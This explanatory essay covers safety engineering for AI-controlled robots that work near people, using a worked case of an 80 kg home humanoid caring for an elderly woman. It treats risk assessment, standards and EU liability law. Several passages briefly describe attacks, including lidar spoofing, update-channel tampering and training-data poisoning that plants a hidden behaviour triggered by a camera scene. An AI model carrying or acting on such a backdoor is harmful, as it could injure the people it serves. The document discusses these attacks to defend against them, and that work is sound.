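# Safety engineering for AI-driven robots that work close to people

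## The robots, and the two professions that protect people from them

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical machine, such as a car or a drone. The hardest cases are robots that work within arm's reach of people in factories, care homes and private houses. A fault in such a robot, a bad decision by its software or an attack through its network connection can break someone's wrist. Safety engineers, who keep machines from injuring people, and security specialists, who keep intruders out of computers, each know part of this problem. The two professions developed separately, and it is not settled whether the people responsible for AI security must now prevent physical and psychological harm as well as protect data and money.

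### What sets these robots apart

Most robots at work today are factory arms. An engineer programs a path, the arm repeats it thousands of times a day, and a fence keeps people out of its reach. Since the path is fixed, the engineer can check every movement before production starts.

A robot that runs on a learned model usually uses a vision-language-action model, which takes in the current camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs a short sequence of target positions for the joints. Motor controllers move the joints to those positions, the cameras capture the changed scene, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second. The robot's path comes from patterns the model learned from training examples, so an engineer cannot read through it in advance as they could a program.

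*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, makes much the same distinction. It uses "robotics" for all physical robots, including those that follow a fixed program or that a person steers from a distance, and "embodied AI" for agents whose learned intelligence works in a closed loop with their surroundings. A welding arm that follows a fixed program in a car plant is therefore a robot but not embodied AI. The loop matters for safety because physics can enlarge an error before anything corrects it. For example, a robot that slightly misjudges where a table ends can drop a cup on the floor.

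The instructions are open-ended too ("tidy up in here"), and the people nearby have usually had no training. A factory can decide who enters a robot's cell, but a household robot has to work around visitors, grandchildren and pets.

### How many there are

Humanoids are still rare. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 cm, in 2025. In the same year, suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, mainly for transport, hospitality and cleaning, and about 34.2 million consumer robots, most of them simple domestic machines. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026).

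The figure of 7,000 humanoids comes from a sample of 238 service-robot suppliers, and the federation does not scale its data up to the whole industry. The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) adds that a robot can count as a humanoid without legs, and that the tally leaves out consumer and military models. The 7,000 therefore include robots on wheels but no home robots. Many of the buyers were research institutions or companies gathering data to train AI models. Bank of America's researchers expect 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. For now, anyone judging the safety of a home humanoid has very little injury history to go on.

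The robots are still unfinished. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that humanoids from the American company Figure completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 homes that were new to them. A model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. This is fast progress, but nearly half the trials were still incomplete. The results also don't measure whether the robots endangered anyone while doing the tasks.

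### A worked case

As an invented example, a two-legged robot weighing 80 kg works in the home of an older woman who is unsteady on her feet. It brings her hot drinks, steadies her when she stands up, and talks with her through the day. A learned model controls its movements, and the manufacturer sends it updates over the internet.

Parts of this exist already. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes NEO, a home humanoid from 1X that is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit. It takes spoken requests, and a 1X employee can steer it remotely through tasks it has not learned. 1X blocks cooking at first. The invented robot is much heavier than NEO and does things that a cautious manufacturer would put off. It is also heavier than the average current humanoid, which weighs 66 kg according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller,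 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE.

The robot has those jobs because each one challenges a different part of safety engineering. Hot tea can injure someone without the robot touching her. Contact is the purpose of steadying a person, but most robot safety work treats contact as something to prevent or soften. Prather and Keller place helping an elderly person out of bed beyond the current standard for collaborative robots. The robot has two legs and weighs 80 kg, so it could trap someone if it fell, and cutting the power may cause the fall. Daily conversation gives the robot some influence over her mood and habits. Because of updates, the robot an assessor approved in March may behave differently in June.

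### How machine safety grew out of accidents

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in New Jersey in 1961. The first known death came eighteen years later, at a Ford plant in Michigan. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Robert Williams went into the third level of a robotic storage area to look into a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. (The court dates this to 26 January 1979; most accounts give the 25th.) Posch (2026) writes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that half an hour passed before anyone found his body.

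According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, Williams's family claimed that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded $10 million against Litton, the manufacturer. Litton settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford, but lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989).

Two later deaths occurred after workers came within reach of robots that still had power. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, went to repair a robot arm behind a fence. Unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Posch writes that Urada climbed over it and then accidentally set the arm moving. His colleagues did not know how to stop it. In July 1984 an American die-casting operator walked into the reach of a running robot, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the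 back end of the machine pinned him against a steel post. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, notes that he had fifteen years' experience in die-casting and had finished a robotics course three weeks earlier.

In both deaths, the machine moved normally while a person was in the way. Neither death required a broken part. The Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns* reports that the International Labour Organization attributed most robot accidents to human error, but also asked designers to build protection into the equipment. The request to designers looks better in hindsight. It is poor design to rely on people never walking in, since an experienced man did so even though he had just taken a course.

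GlobalSpec's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* lists editions of the American robot safety standard, R15.06, going back to June 1986. The international standard, ISO 10218, had a 1992 edition. Its later revision drew on the safeguarding rules in the 1999 American edition, as Fryman explains in *Robot Safety Standard to be Revised*. The current ISO edition, from 2025, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the integrators who build robots into a production line. The American version adds a part for the users of robot cells, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. This division of labour relies on a workplace with an integrator to install the robot and an employer to run it, and the woman with the home robot has neither.

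### The words safety engineers use

The profession has a precise vocabulary, most of it laid down in international standards for machinery. Applied to the home robot, the main terms work like this:

- *Harm* is injury or damage to a person's health, such as a scald on the woman's forearm. How far "health" takes in the mind is less clear.
- A *hazard* is a possible source of harm. The cup of hot tea is one, even while it sits safely on a tray.
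- *Risk* is the severity of a harm combined with how likely it is. A small scald every few months and a broken hip once in twenty years are different risks from the same robot.
- *Residual risk* is the risk left after protective measures: the cup now has a lid, but a little tea can still escape through the spout.
- A *safety function* is a control function whose failure would raise the risk at once, for instance the one that halts the arm when she leans into its path.
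- *Functional safety* is the discipline of making safety functions work reliably enough. An engineer might wire two sensors to that halt, so that one dead sensor cannot disable it.
- A *performance level* is a grade from a to e for how reliable a safety function is. If the halt meets level d, it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours.
- *Safety* is protection of people from harm, whatever its cause. The woman should stay unhurt whether a worn joint, a bad decision or an intruder tips the cup.
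- *Security* is protection of a system from deliberate interference, for example a check that blocks any update the manufacturer has not signed.

ISO 13849-1 sets each performance level by the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave a safety function unable to act when somebody needs it. Level a allows a frequency just under 10⁻⁴. Level d lies between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, and level e between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. At the upper limit of level d, a home robot that stays on day and night would average one dangerous failure about every 114 years. A fleet of 10,000 such robots runs for 87.6 million hours a year, so it could have up to 87 dangerous failures a year at level d and fewer than nine at level e. Most would hurt nobody, because nobody would be leaning into the arm's path at that moment.

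The grade covers only reliability. It does not show that halting was the right response, or that the designer anticipated every situation in which the robot should halt.

### How security grew up around data and payments

Computer security, by contrast, began with protecting secret information. In 1970 a committee led by the computer scientist Willis Ware reported to the US Defense Department on the danger of letting people with different clearances share one computer. Protecting money soon became a concern too. The US government adopted a standard cipher in 1977, and banks used it to protect transfers and the PINs of cash cards. In 1988 a student's self-copying program disabled a good part of the early internet, which led to the first national team for responding to computer emergencies. In 2004 the large card companies merged their separate rules into one security standard for any business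 that handles card payments.

Over those decades the field settled on three properties to defend. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, integrity means that they cannot alter it, and availability means that authorized users can access it. Typical losses were leaked records, forged payments and servers that stopped working. Injury was rarely a concern, because a system such as one that processes payments cannot physically hurt anyone.

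Safety engineers can often treat failures as random and estimate an hourly rate for them. Such a rate makes little sense for attacks, because an attacker chooses when to act and can try the same method on every robot of a model in one afternoon. The two professions also disagree about changing a finished product. Security engineers want to fix a vulnerability within days, while safety engineers are wary of changing anything that has passed its assessment.

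The separation persists in research on humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrate on physical safety and give less attention to cybersecurity.

Safety and security are hard to separate in a robot. Feng and colleagues give the example of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An attacker can fire false pulses at the sensor to make the robot detect an obstacle that isn't there, and an unlucky reflection can cause the same error. Traditionally, the attack is a security problem and the reflection a safety problem, even though the resulting collision is the same. Feng and colleagues regard a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, as a decisive break with this separation. That seems to overstate its importance, since this kind of technical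 report offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

### From broken parts to bad decisions

The same survey divides the history of robot safety into three stages, each with a different main concern. With industrial robots, the concern was component failure, such as a stuck sensor or a faulty control program. Engineers responded with hazard analysis, duplicated parts and reliability grades. With collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, the concern became physical contact. The specification ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force and pressure the human body can take. ISO (2016) limited the specification to industrial robots but noted that its principles can be useful elsewhere.

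The newest concern is unsafe decisions, where every part works but the robot still does something dangerous because it has misjudged an open and partly hidden world. Self-driving cars drew attention to this problem. Feng and colleagues call it the least codified of the three, with standards still being developed.

The stages are a little too neat as history. The deaths of 1981 and 1984 fall in the era of component failure, but neither required a component to fail. The stages work better as a set of questions to ask about any one robot. The survey also treats them as cumulative, so a robot with a learned model still needs interlocks and soft contact.

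The home robot shows why. If a force sensor in its hand sticks at zero, the robot squeezes the woman's arm harder and harder because a component has failed. If the sensor works but the designer set the permitted grip too high for thin skin and old bones, the problem is contact. A third kind of problem arises if she asks for help getting up while the robot is holding her tea, and the model starts on both jobs at once. Nothing has broken and no grip exceeds its limit, but the robot is now holding hot liquid above a person who is losing her balance.

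To cover all of this, including attacks, Feng and colleagues define safety as a system's ability to stay controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with what people intend. These properties are useful to test, but they describe the machine, and a robot could score well on all four and still scald someone. The older definition is a better guide for whoever has to approve the home robot, because it starts from the person who might get hurt. It also applies whether or not the harm is deliberate. An intruder with access to the update channel could falsify the sensor reading, raise the grip limit or alter the model, and the woman would still need protection from the result.

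## Deciding what the duty covers: data, bodies and minds

Suppose three things go wrong in the home robot's first year. It spills tea on the woman's forearm. She gradually stops phoning her friends because the robot is always there to talk to. A stranger copies video of her bedroom from the manufacturer's servers. An assessor who considers only injuries will address the spill but not the other two problems, because every later step of the assessment covers only the losses chosen at the start.

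The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, also requires a manufacturer to determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, before identifying any hazard. But the regulation already specifies what must be protected: people's health and safety and, where appropriate, domestic animals, property and the environment. The copied video doesn't obviously fit that list, so the assessor has to include it deliberately or leave it to someone else.

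### Who protects the person?

Some writers hold that AI security now includes human safety. *AI is interacting with the real world*, a World Economic Forum article that gives its author's views rather than the Forum's, supports this with examples. In one, an attacker inverts a car's control logic so that it slows down when it should accelerate. In another, someone reprograms a medicine warehouse robot to put the wrong drugs in correctly labelled containers. The warehouse example is more useful because the patient who takes the wrong drug may never come near the robot.

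The article concludes that cybersecurity and safety share the responsibility for protecting people, which is a much milder claim than giving that responsibility to security. Its proposed remedies include hardware limits and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI's decisions. Safety engineers fitted such devices to machines long before those machines used learned models.

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) draw the scope wider still. They sort the risks into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and include deliberate harm alongside accidents under the physical heading. They address governments, calling for certification before deployment and clearer liability, and leave open which regulator should do the testing. Because their scope is meant for public policy, it doesn't settle whether security should have a larger role within a company, or which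 department should be responsible for a physical injury.

Industrial robot standards cover security more narrowly. The changes that ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists for the new edition include cybersecurity requirements "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". On this view, the safety engineer decides which functions protect people, and the security engineer protects those functions from tampering. A flaw that lets an intruder raise the arm's speed limit is in scope, but one that only lets them copy the production schedule is not.

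This makes one profession clearly responsible for physical safety. It suits the home robot less well, because the bedroom video would be out of scope for the same reason as the production schedule. The standard doesn't apply to the home robot anyway. ANSI lists aids for physically impaired people and consumer service among the excluded uses, although designers can borrow the standard's principles.

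Feng and colleagues want to treat safety and security as one discipline, and they note that Chinese has one word for both, *anquan*. They define safety to cover both faults and attacks because, they argue, separate assessments miss harms that cross from one team's area into another's. In one of their examples, an attacker slips a manipulated recording of a movement into the training data. The model learns a hidden behavior from it, and much later a particular scene in front of the camera triggers that behavior.

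In the home robot, a patterned blanket could trigger a learned habit of letting go of the woman's arm. A safety engineer who tests the hand would find no fault, and a security engineer who checks the network that week would find no intruder, because the intruder finished a year earlier. This is a good reason for the two professions to analyse the robot together, but a weaker reason to merge their responsibilities, because if both own every hazard, each can assume that the other has dealt with it. The joint definition also omits harm to the mind, and Feng and colleagues leave the social, legal and economic effects of robots outside their survey.

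### If a hacked robot can injure, is injury a security matter?

The case for extending security to physical harm is that a compromised robot can injure someone, so preventing the compromise would prevent the injury. The people who prevent compromises would therefore be responsible for protecting bodies.

The premises are sound. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give the example of a hijacked self-driving car, where the break-in is a security failure and the crash that follows is a safety failure. But the conclusion covers more than the premises do. The injuries that a fleet of robots causes in a year are a sum:

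injuries = those from component faults + those from wrong decisions + those from foreseeable misuse + those from attacks

Perfect security would prevent injuries from attacks but leave the number from other causes roughly unchanged. In an invented example, 10,000 home robots injure 40 people a year: 6 through faults, 18 through wrong decisions, 12 through misuse and 4 through attacks. Stopping every attack would still leave 36 injuries. The real share from attacks could be far larger, since one intruder with access to the update channel might reach every robot at once. Attacks could injure no one for nine years and thousands of people in the tenth. Even then, stopping them would not prevent injuries from faults such as a stuck force sensor.

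Lin and colleagues explain why protecting against accidents and protecting against attackers require different tools. Noise on the line may garble a message. To detect this, the sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which the receiver recalculates and compares. An intelligent attacker can get around this check by changing the message and attaching a fresh checksum. To prevent that, the sender has to calculate the number with a secret key.

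In the home robot, the message might be a force reading sent from the hand to the controller. A checksum detects errors caused by electrical noise, and a keyed code also detects tampering by an intruder. Neither helps when the model commands the robot to lift the woman while it is still holding her tea, because that command came from the right computer with the right key and nobody altered it on the way.

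The terms of the sum do affect one another. Lin and colleagues observe that attackers can exploit weaknesses that began as safety flaws, such as a model accepting input too readily. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would then reduce both wrong decisions and successful attacks. A cap on grip force, set in a circuit that neither the model nor the network can reach, protects the woman's arm whether the command to grip harder comes from an attacker or from the model's own mistake. Some of the best protection against attackers is therefore work that a safety engineer would do anyway.

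Lin and colleagues separate the fields by intent, with AI safety covering unintended harm, including psychological harm, and AI security covering deliberate attacks. Machine engineers use "safety" more broadly, to include attacks. Intent is a good guide to choosing tools, but it shouldn't determine whether the woman gets protection. The robot has to stop in time whether or not the harm is intended, and investigators may need weeks after a collision to establish intent.

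The need to redefine security is also smaller than the argument for extension implies. Lin and colleagues list an AI system's critical functions, along with its models and data, among the assets that security protects. The function that halts the arm when the woman leans into its path is surely one of these critical functions. So security already has a limited duty towards her body, which is to prevent attacks that could injure her and to keep the safety functions working if an attack gets through.

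### What standards and laws count as harm

Whether the duty covers minds as well as bodies depends partly on what "harm" means, and the main texts define it differently.

Committees that write international safety standards share a guide, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The 1999 edition appeared narrower because it referred to "physical injury or damage to the health of people", wording still found in the entry *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary. The 2014 edition dropped the word "physical".

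The guide's definition could include mental health, but the deletion of "physical" is weak evidence that anyone intended this. Even in the old wording, "physical" may have applied only to "injury", which would have left "damage to the health" open. The foreword to the 2014 edition, which lists the main changes, doesn't mention the deletion. A note on the guide's scope is more helpful because it allows for long-term health consequences, and the woman's withdrawal from her friends would be a slow process of that kind.

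Some of the guide's other terms fit her case. She counts as a vulnerable consumer, meaning someone at greater risk because of age or physical or mental condition, among other reasons. Predictable misuse covers her likely behaviour, since it includes what elderly people do with a product. "Tolerable risk", the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", is harder to apply. An assessor can use kettles to judge how much risk of scalding society accepts, but there is no similar reference yet for dependence on a talking robot.

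The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health, again without restricting health to the body. Annex III, which contains the binding safety requirements, mentions psychological stress in two places. Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress, or reduce them to the minimum possible. Several of its principles come from factory work, such as avoiding a pace that the machine sets. Another, well suited to home robots, is that a machine with self-evolving behaviour should, where relevant, respond to people appropriately in words and gestures, and tell them what it is about to do and why. Announcing "I'm going to take your arm now" would be a simple way for a robot to comply.

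This duty applies to operators under the intended conditions of use. The woman presumably counts as an operator because she gives the robot orders, but a visiting grandchild who is terrified of it does not. Section 1.3.7 comes closer to covering the child. It requires manufacturers to adapt the prevention of contact risks and psychological stress to situations where people share a space with the machine or interact with it. But it appears among the rules on moving parts, and it most naturally refers to the fear of a heavy arm swinging past. Months of growing dependence could still count as damage to health under the general definition of risk, but these two sections would give the manufacturer little help in assessing it.

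The regulation may not apply. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, but its Article 3 doesn't define "household appliance". A washing machine is clearly one, and an 80 kg humanoid with a wireless connection, sold to private homes, might be one too. If so, the regulation's duties on psychological stress would not apply to it. The manufacturer has to settle this before planning how to get the robot approved.

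Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research lab for the safety of physical AI, go further and write that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact. That is too sweeping, because Guide 51 has a note on long-term health and the Machinery Regulation has rules on hot materials, noise and hazardous substances. Still, one of their examples, a robot handing a knife to a toddler, is hard to dismiss. The cut would count as harm under any of these texts, but engineers lack a good method for predicting such a chain of events when the robot never touches the child.

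### What a victim can claim

Liability law is clearer about the mind. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) entitles people to compensation from a manufacturer without having to prove that it was negligent. Article 6 limits this to three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health"
- damage to property, with some exceptions
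- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes

The preamble adds that psychological damage must be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require therapy or treatment. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of a chatbot that induces a user to harm himself. The woman might have a claim if a defect in the robot made her depressed and a doctor diagnosed it, but not if she only phoned her friends less. The Machinery Regulation sets a lower threshold and applies earlier, since a designer has to reduce stress before the machine is sold, without waiting for a diagnosis.

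If a faulty update deletes the woman's family photographs and she has no backup, she can claim the cost of restoring them under the directive. If a stranger copies the bedroom video, she has to rely on data protection law instead. The directive does not impose liability for privacy infringements, discrimination or pure economic loss by themselves.

The law is much less restrictive about the causes of harm. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. If a security hole makes the robot less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited it. A claimant's own negligence can count against them, for example if they ignored an update that would have closed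 the hole.

So an injured person doesn't need to work out whether a safety engineer or a security engineer was at fault. She must prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Where the workings of an AI system make this excessively difficult, courts can accept proof that a defect, or its causal role, was likely. The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Manufacturers will probably try this defence often with learned controllers, whose failures are hard to predict. Member states may restrict it for particular types of product.

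In the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. Robots already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive. A big software update might bring one of them under the new rules, since the preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly marketed when it is changed.

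All of this concerns compensation after damage has occurred. The directive doesn't specify how to design a robot or require manufacturers to provide updates. But it shows that a single legal responsibility can cover engineering work that is divided.

### Dividing the work for the home robot

The home robot's manufacturer should be accountable to people outside the company for everything under its control, and someone inside it should lead on each combination of cause and harm. The lead produces evidence before the robot is sold that the risk is tolerable, and acts if the harm occurs anyway. The table shows a proposed way to assign this work, though neither Guide 51 nor the EU texts prescribe it. The human-factors specialist in the table studies how people respond to machines.

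| Cause | Harm to the body | Harm to the mind | Harm to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | Safety engineer: a force sensor sticks and the grip tightens | Human-factors specialist, with the safety engineer: repeated stumbles make her afraid to cross the room | Software engineer: a failing memory chip erases her photographs |
| Wrong decision | Safety engineer, with the team that trained the model: the robot lifts her while holding tea | Human-factors specialist, with the model team: its conversation discourages her from seeing friends | Data protection officer, with the model team: it repeats her medical details to a visitor |
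| Foreseeable misuse | Safety engineer: a grandchild hangs on the arm | Human-factors specialist: she comes to use a household helper as her only company | Data protection officer: her son watches her through the camera without telling her |
| Attack | Security engineer for keeping intruders out, safety engineer for limits that hold if one gets in | Security engineer, with the human-factors specialist: an intruder speaks through the robot at night | Security engineer: a stranger copies the bedroom video |

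Security leads or shares the lead in only three of the twelve cells, all in the bottom row. This follows from the sum of injuries above. The job is still substantial, because the bottom row includes the cases where thousands of robots could go wrong at the same time.

The attack on the body has two names because two engineers have separate responsibilities for it. The security engineer has to make it unlikely that an intruder gets in. The safety engineer has to plan as though an intruder will get in one day, and keep the grip limit somewhere the intruder can't change it. If either engineer treats the other's work as sufficient, the woman has one layer of protection instead of two.

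The safety engineer leads on wrong decisions, although the model team understands the model far better and will supply most of the evidence. The people who trained a model are badly placed to judge whether it is ready, so someone outside the team needs the authority to hold back a release.

Misuse and attack are closer than the table suggests. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines foreseeable misuse as use that the instructions don't intend but that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Suppose the woman's nephew switches off the grip limit. This is misuse if he wants the robot to carry heavier shopping, but it is an attack if he wants to hurt her, even though he has the password. Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders among the adversaries that security must address. The robot can't distinguish the two cases, so the sensible design lets nobody in the house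 switch off the limit.

The hardest case may be the intruder who speaks through the robot at night to an older woman living alone. Nothing touches her and no data leaves the house, but she might be too frightened to sleep for weeks. A security engineer would record a breach of integrity, perhaps a minor one, because the intruder changed nothing permanently. A safety engineer who works from contact limits would record nothing. Both could do their usual jobs properly and still underrate the harm. That is the best reason to include someone with expertise in psychology, even before assessing the strength of the evidence on psychological effects.

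### What a product assessment cannot decide

Some effects of home robots remain outside the scope of the assessment, however wide the assessor makes it. If the robot takes over the work of the woman's paid carer, the carer may lose her job. No defect would have caused that loss, and neither a lid on the cup nor a force limit would prevent it. Perlo and colleagues point out that economic harm may arise because the robots work too well. The obvious way for the manufacturer to reduce that harm would be to make the robot less useful. Weighing the carer's wages against the woman's independence is a political choice, and the manufacturer has an interest in the outcome.

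If the duty leaves such matters out, it is not clear that anyone else will deal with them. Perlo and colleagues compared US, UK and EU policies for conventional robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents, and found a significant lack of governance frameworks for all three on job losses, inequality and the concentration of power. They found the same for human attachment to robots, although the EU's liability directive now covers that in the extreme case where a defective product makes someone ill.

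Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* draws the boundary in roughly the same place as the table. It treats malicious use, misaligned goals, accidents, emotional dependency and privacy as especially suited to technical solutions, and leaves inequality and the centralisation of power mainly to governance. It also leaves out harm that the developer intends, which the table is poorly equipped to handle because every role in it works for the manufacturer. If the company tunes the robot's conversation to keep the woman lonely and subscribed, the people in those roles may not be free to object, and only an outside authority can step in.

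Alt and colleagues worry about effects at an even larger scale. A few owners of robot fleets could capture most of what the fleets produce. Buildings and workplaces could change to suit machines in ways that are hard to reverse, and coups could become easier once they no longer need the support of human soldiers. These are forecasts, and some are far removed from the everyday tasks of a single robot. An assessor who examines one product would also miss these effects, since each robot in a fleet of 10,000 could pass every test while the company that updates them all becomes very powerful.

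Some harms with social causes still fall within the duty. If the carer's visits stop when the robot arrives, the woman may become more isolated, which could harm her health, whoever cancelled them. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim under the liability directive, but a robot that is worse at detecting people in wheelchairs will collide with them more often, and that is an ordinary physical risk. It is for legislators to decide whether one company should have the power to command 10,000 robots in private homes, but the assessor can record who is able to send such a command and how many people have to approve it.

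## Finding the hazards and estimating the risk

After deciding which losses count, the assessor works out how the home robot could cause them. Machine builders mostly follow ISO 12100, a general risk assessment standard from 2010. Its steps, in order, are to state the limits of use, list the hazards, estimate each risk, judge whether it is acceptable, reduce it if it isn't, and repeat the process. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, lists a July 2026 draft of a new edition, whose public enquiry ran until 14 September.

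The procedure suits a machine with a known set of jobs. A robot that takes spoken instructions has no such set, which causes most of the difficulty in assessing the home robot.

### Stating the limits

The limits of use describe what the machine is for, who will be near it, where it works and for how long. *Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, includes in these limits the users' training and the exposure of people who don't operate the machine. For the home robot, the assessor might list flat indoor floors, an untrained user who is unsteady on her feet, visiting grandchildren, and 2,000 hours of activity a year, or about five and a half hours a day.

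ISO's *Robotics* (2019), a guide to applying the personal care robot standard ISO 13482, assesses a similar machine, a wheeled robot that fetches and carries for elderly people at home. The robot is 1.5 m tall and weighs 150 kg. It may pour a drink from a bottle, but its limits rule out steps, steeper slopes, and sharp or very hot objects. According to the guide, some of these limits were added partway through the assessment to exclude hazards and make the work easier.

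A ban on hot drinks is acceptable if the robot can enforce it. A heat sensor in the hand could make it refuse a hot cup. If the ban exists only in the manual, the woman will probably hand the robot her tea within a week, and the scald goes back on the list of hazards as foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer in the worked case wants to sell a robot that serves tea, so serving tea remains part of the intended use.

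### From hazards to measures

ISO 13482 and ISO 12100 both contain checklists that help with the next step, though ISO warns that the list for care robots is not exhaustive. Lundteigen recommends holding a workshop with people from all the relevant disciplines and considering the machine's whole life, including maintenance, fault-finding and disposal. For example, the home robot might be safe while it carries tea but crush someone's fingers when they change its battery.

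For each hazard, the assessor rates how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether people could avoid it. In ISO's guide, these ratings lead to a risk index from 1 to 6, where 1 and 2 are low and 5 and 6 are high. The manufacturer decides which index is acceptable and normally justifies the choice. This gives a lot of discretion to the company that wants to sell the robot, so an outside assessor should read the justification closely.

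To reduce a risk, the designer first tries to remove or shrink the hazard by design, turns to safeguards only when design can't do enough, and uses warnings last. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, gives the example of a paper-cutting guillotine, whose knife could cut the operator's hands even at rest. A mechanical link between the knife and the clamping bar keeps the blade covered in its top position, so this hazard needs no safety function.

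For the tea, the equivalent is a mug that seals itself when it tips. A limit on how fast the robot's hand may tilt or accelerate would be a safeguard. A label saying the tea is hot comes last, because it works only if the woman notices it and can act on it.

Any protective measure can introduce a new hazard, so the assessor repeats the risk assessment after adding one. For example, a sealed mug keeps tea hot for longer, and a woman with weak hands may struggle to open it and spill the tea on her lap.

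### Choosing how reliable a safeguard must be

A safeguard that depends on the control system needs a required performance level. ISO 13849-1 offers a way to choose it with three questions, which Hauke and colleagues explain:

- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal?
- Are people exposed seldom or frequently? "Frequently" means more than once every 15 minutes, or for more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time.
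- Can people avoid the harm under some conditions, or scarcely at all?

Choosing the milder answer to all three questions gives level a. A serious injury raises the result by two levels, and frequent exposure and a poor chance of avoiding harm each raise it by one, so the worst answers give level e. The table applies these rules to four hazards of the home robot, using invented ratings.

| Event | Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required level | Design measure | Safety function |
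|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scald: tea spills on her lap | Serious: deep burn on thin skin | Seldom: 12 minutes a day near a full cup | Scarcely possible: she is sitting down | d | Self-sealing mug | Limit the tilt and acceleration of the hand |
| Fall: the robot topples onto her | Serious: it weighs 80 kg | Frequent: it stands near her for hours | Scarcely possible: she can't step aside in time | e | Less weight, lower centre of gravity | Detect lost balance and steer the fall away from her |
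| Trapped hand: the elbow closes on her fingers | Slight: padding keeps it to bruises | Frequent: she often holds the arm | Scarcely possible: the joint closes too fast | c | Cover over the joint | Reverse the joint when it meets resistance |
| Failed support: the arm gives way as she stands | Serious: broken hip | Seldom: ten times a day, a minute each | Scarcely possible: her weight is on the arm | d | Chair with high armrests | Hold the arm steady if the model stops responding |

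The level applies to the safety function in the last column. The assessor rates the risk as though that function did not exist, but may count protection that works independently of the control system. The padding can therefore lower the rated injury to the trapped hand to bruising, provided that it keeps contact with real fingers within the limits for the body.

Small differences can change the ratings. A twentieth of the robot's active day is about 16 minutes. Five more minutes a day near a full cup would turn "seldom" into "frequent" and level d into level e, whose upper limit is ten times lower. Lundteigen's example of a circular saw is similarly debatable. The operator opens a door from time to time to clear out metal shavings, and Lundteigen assigns level d. The first calculation after that assumes that the door opens once a day. Under the 15-minute rule, that would count as seldom if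 each visit is short, and since the operator has room to get away from the blade, the level would be c.

According to Hauke and colleagues, the designer may also lower the level by one grade if they can use reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines to show that the dangerous event is improbable. Home humanoids have no such history yet, so their manufacturers shouldn't make this reduction.

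To meet level e for the fall, the engineers must show that the function fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours. If they can't, they have to go back to the design, and they may conclude that a robot that supports an unsteady woman should have wheels.

### Twenty failures are not twenty injuries

If 10,000 home robots stayed on day and night, a safety function at the upper limit of level d could fail dangerously up to 87 times a year. With the 2,000 active hours from the limits of use, the figure is lower:

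10,000 robots × 2,000 hours = 20 million robot-hours a year

20 million hours × 1 failure per million hours = 20 dangerous failures a year

A single function could fail up to 60 times a year at the upper limit of level c, and up to twice a year at the upper limit of level e. Two functions at the upper limit of level d could together fail up to 40 times a year.

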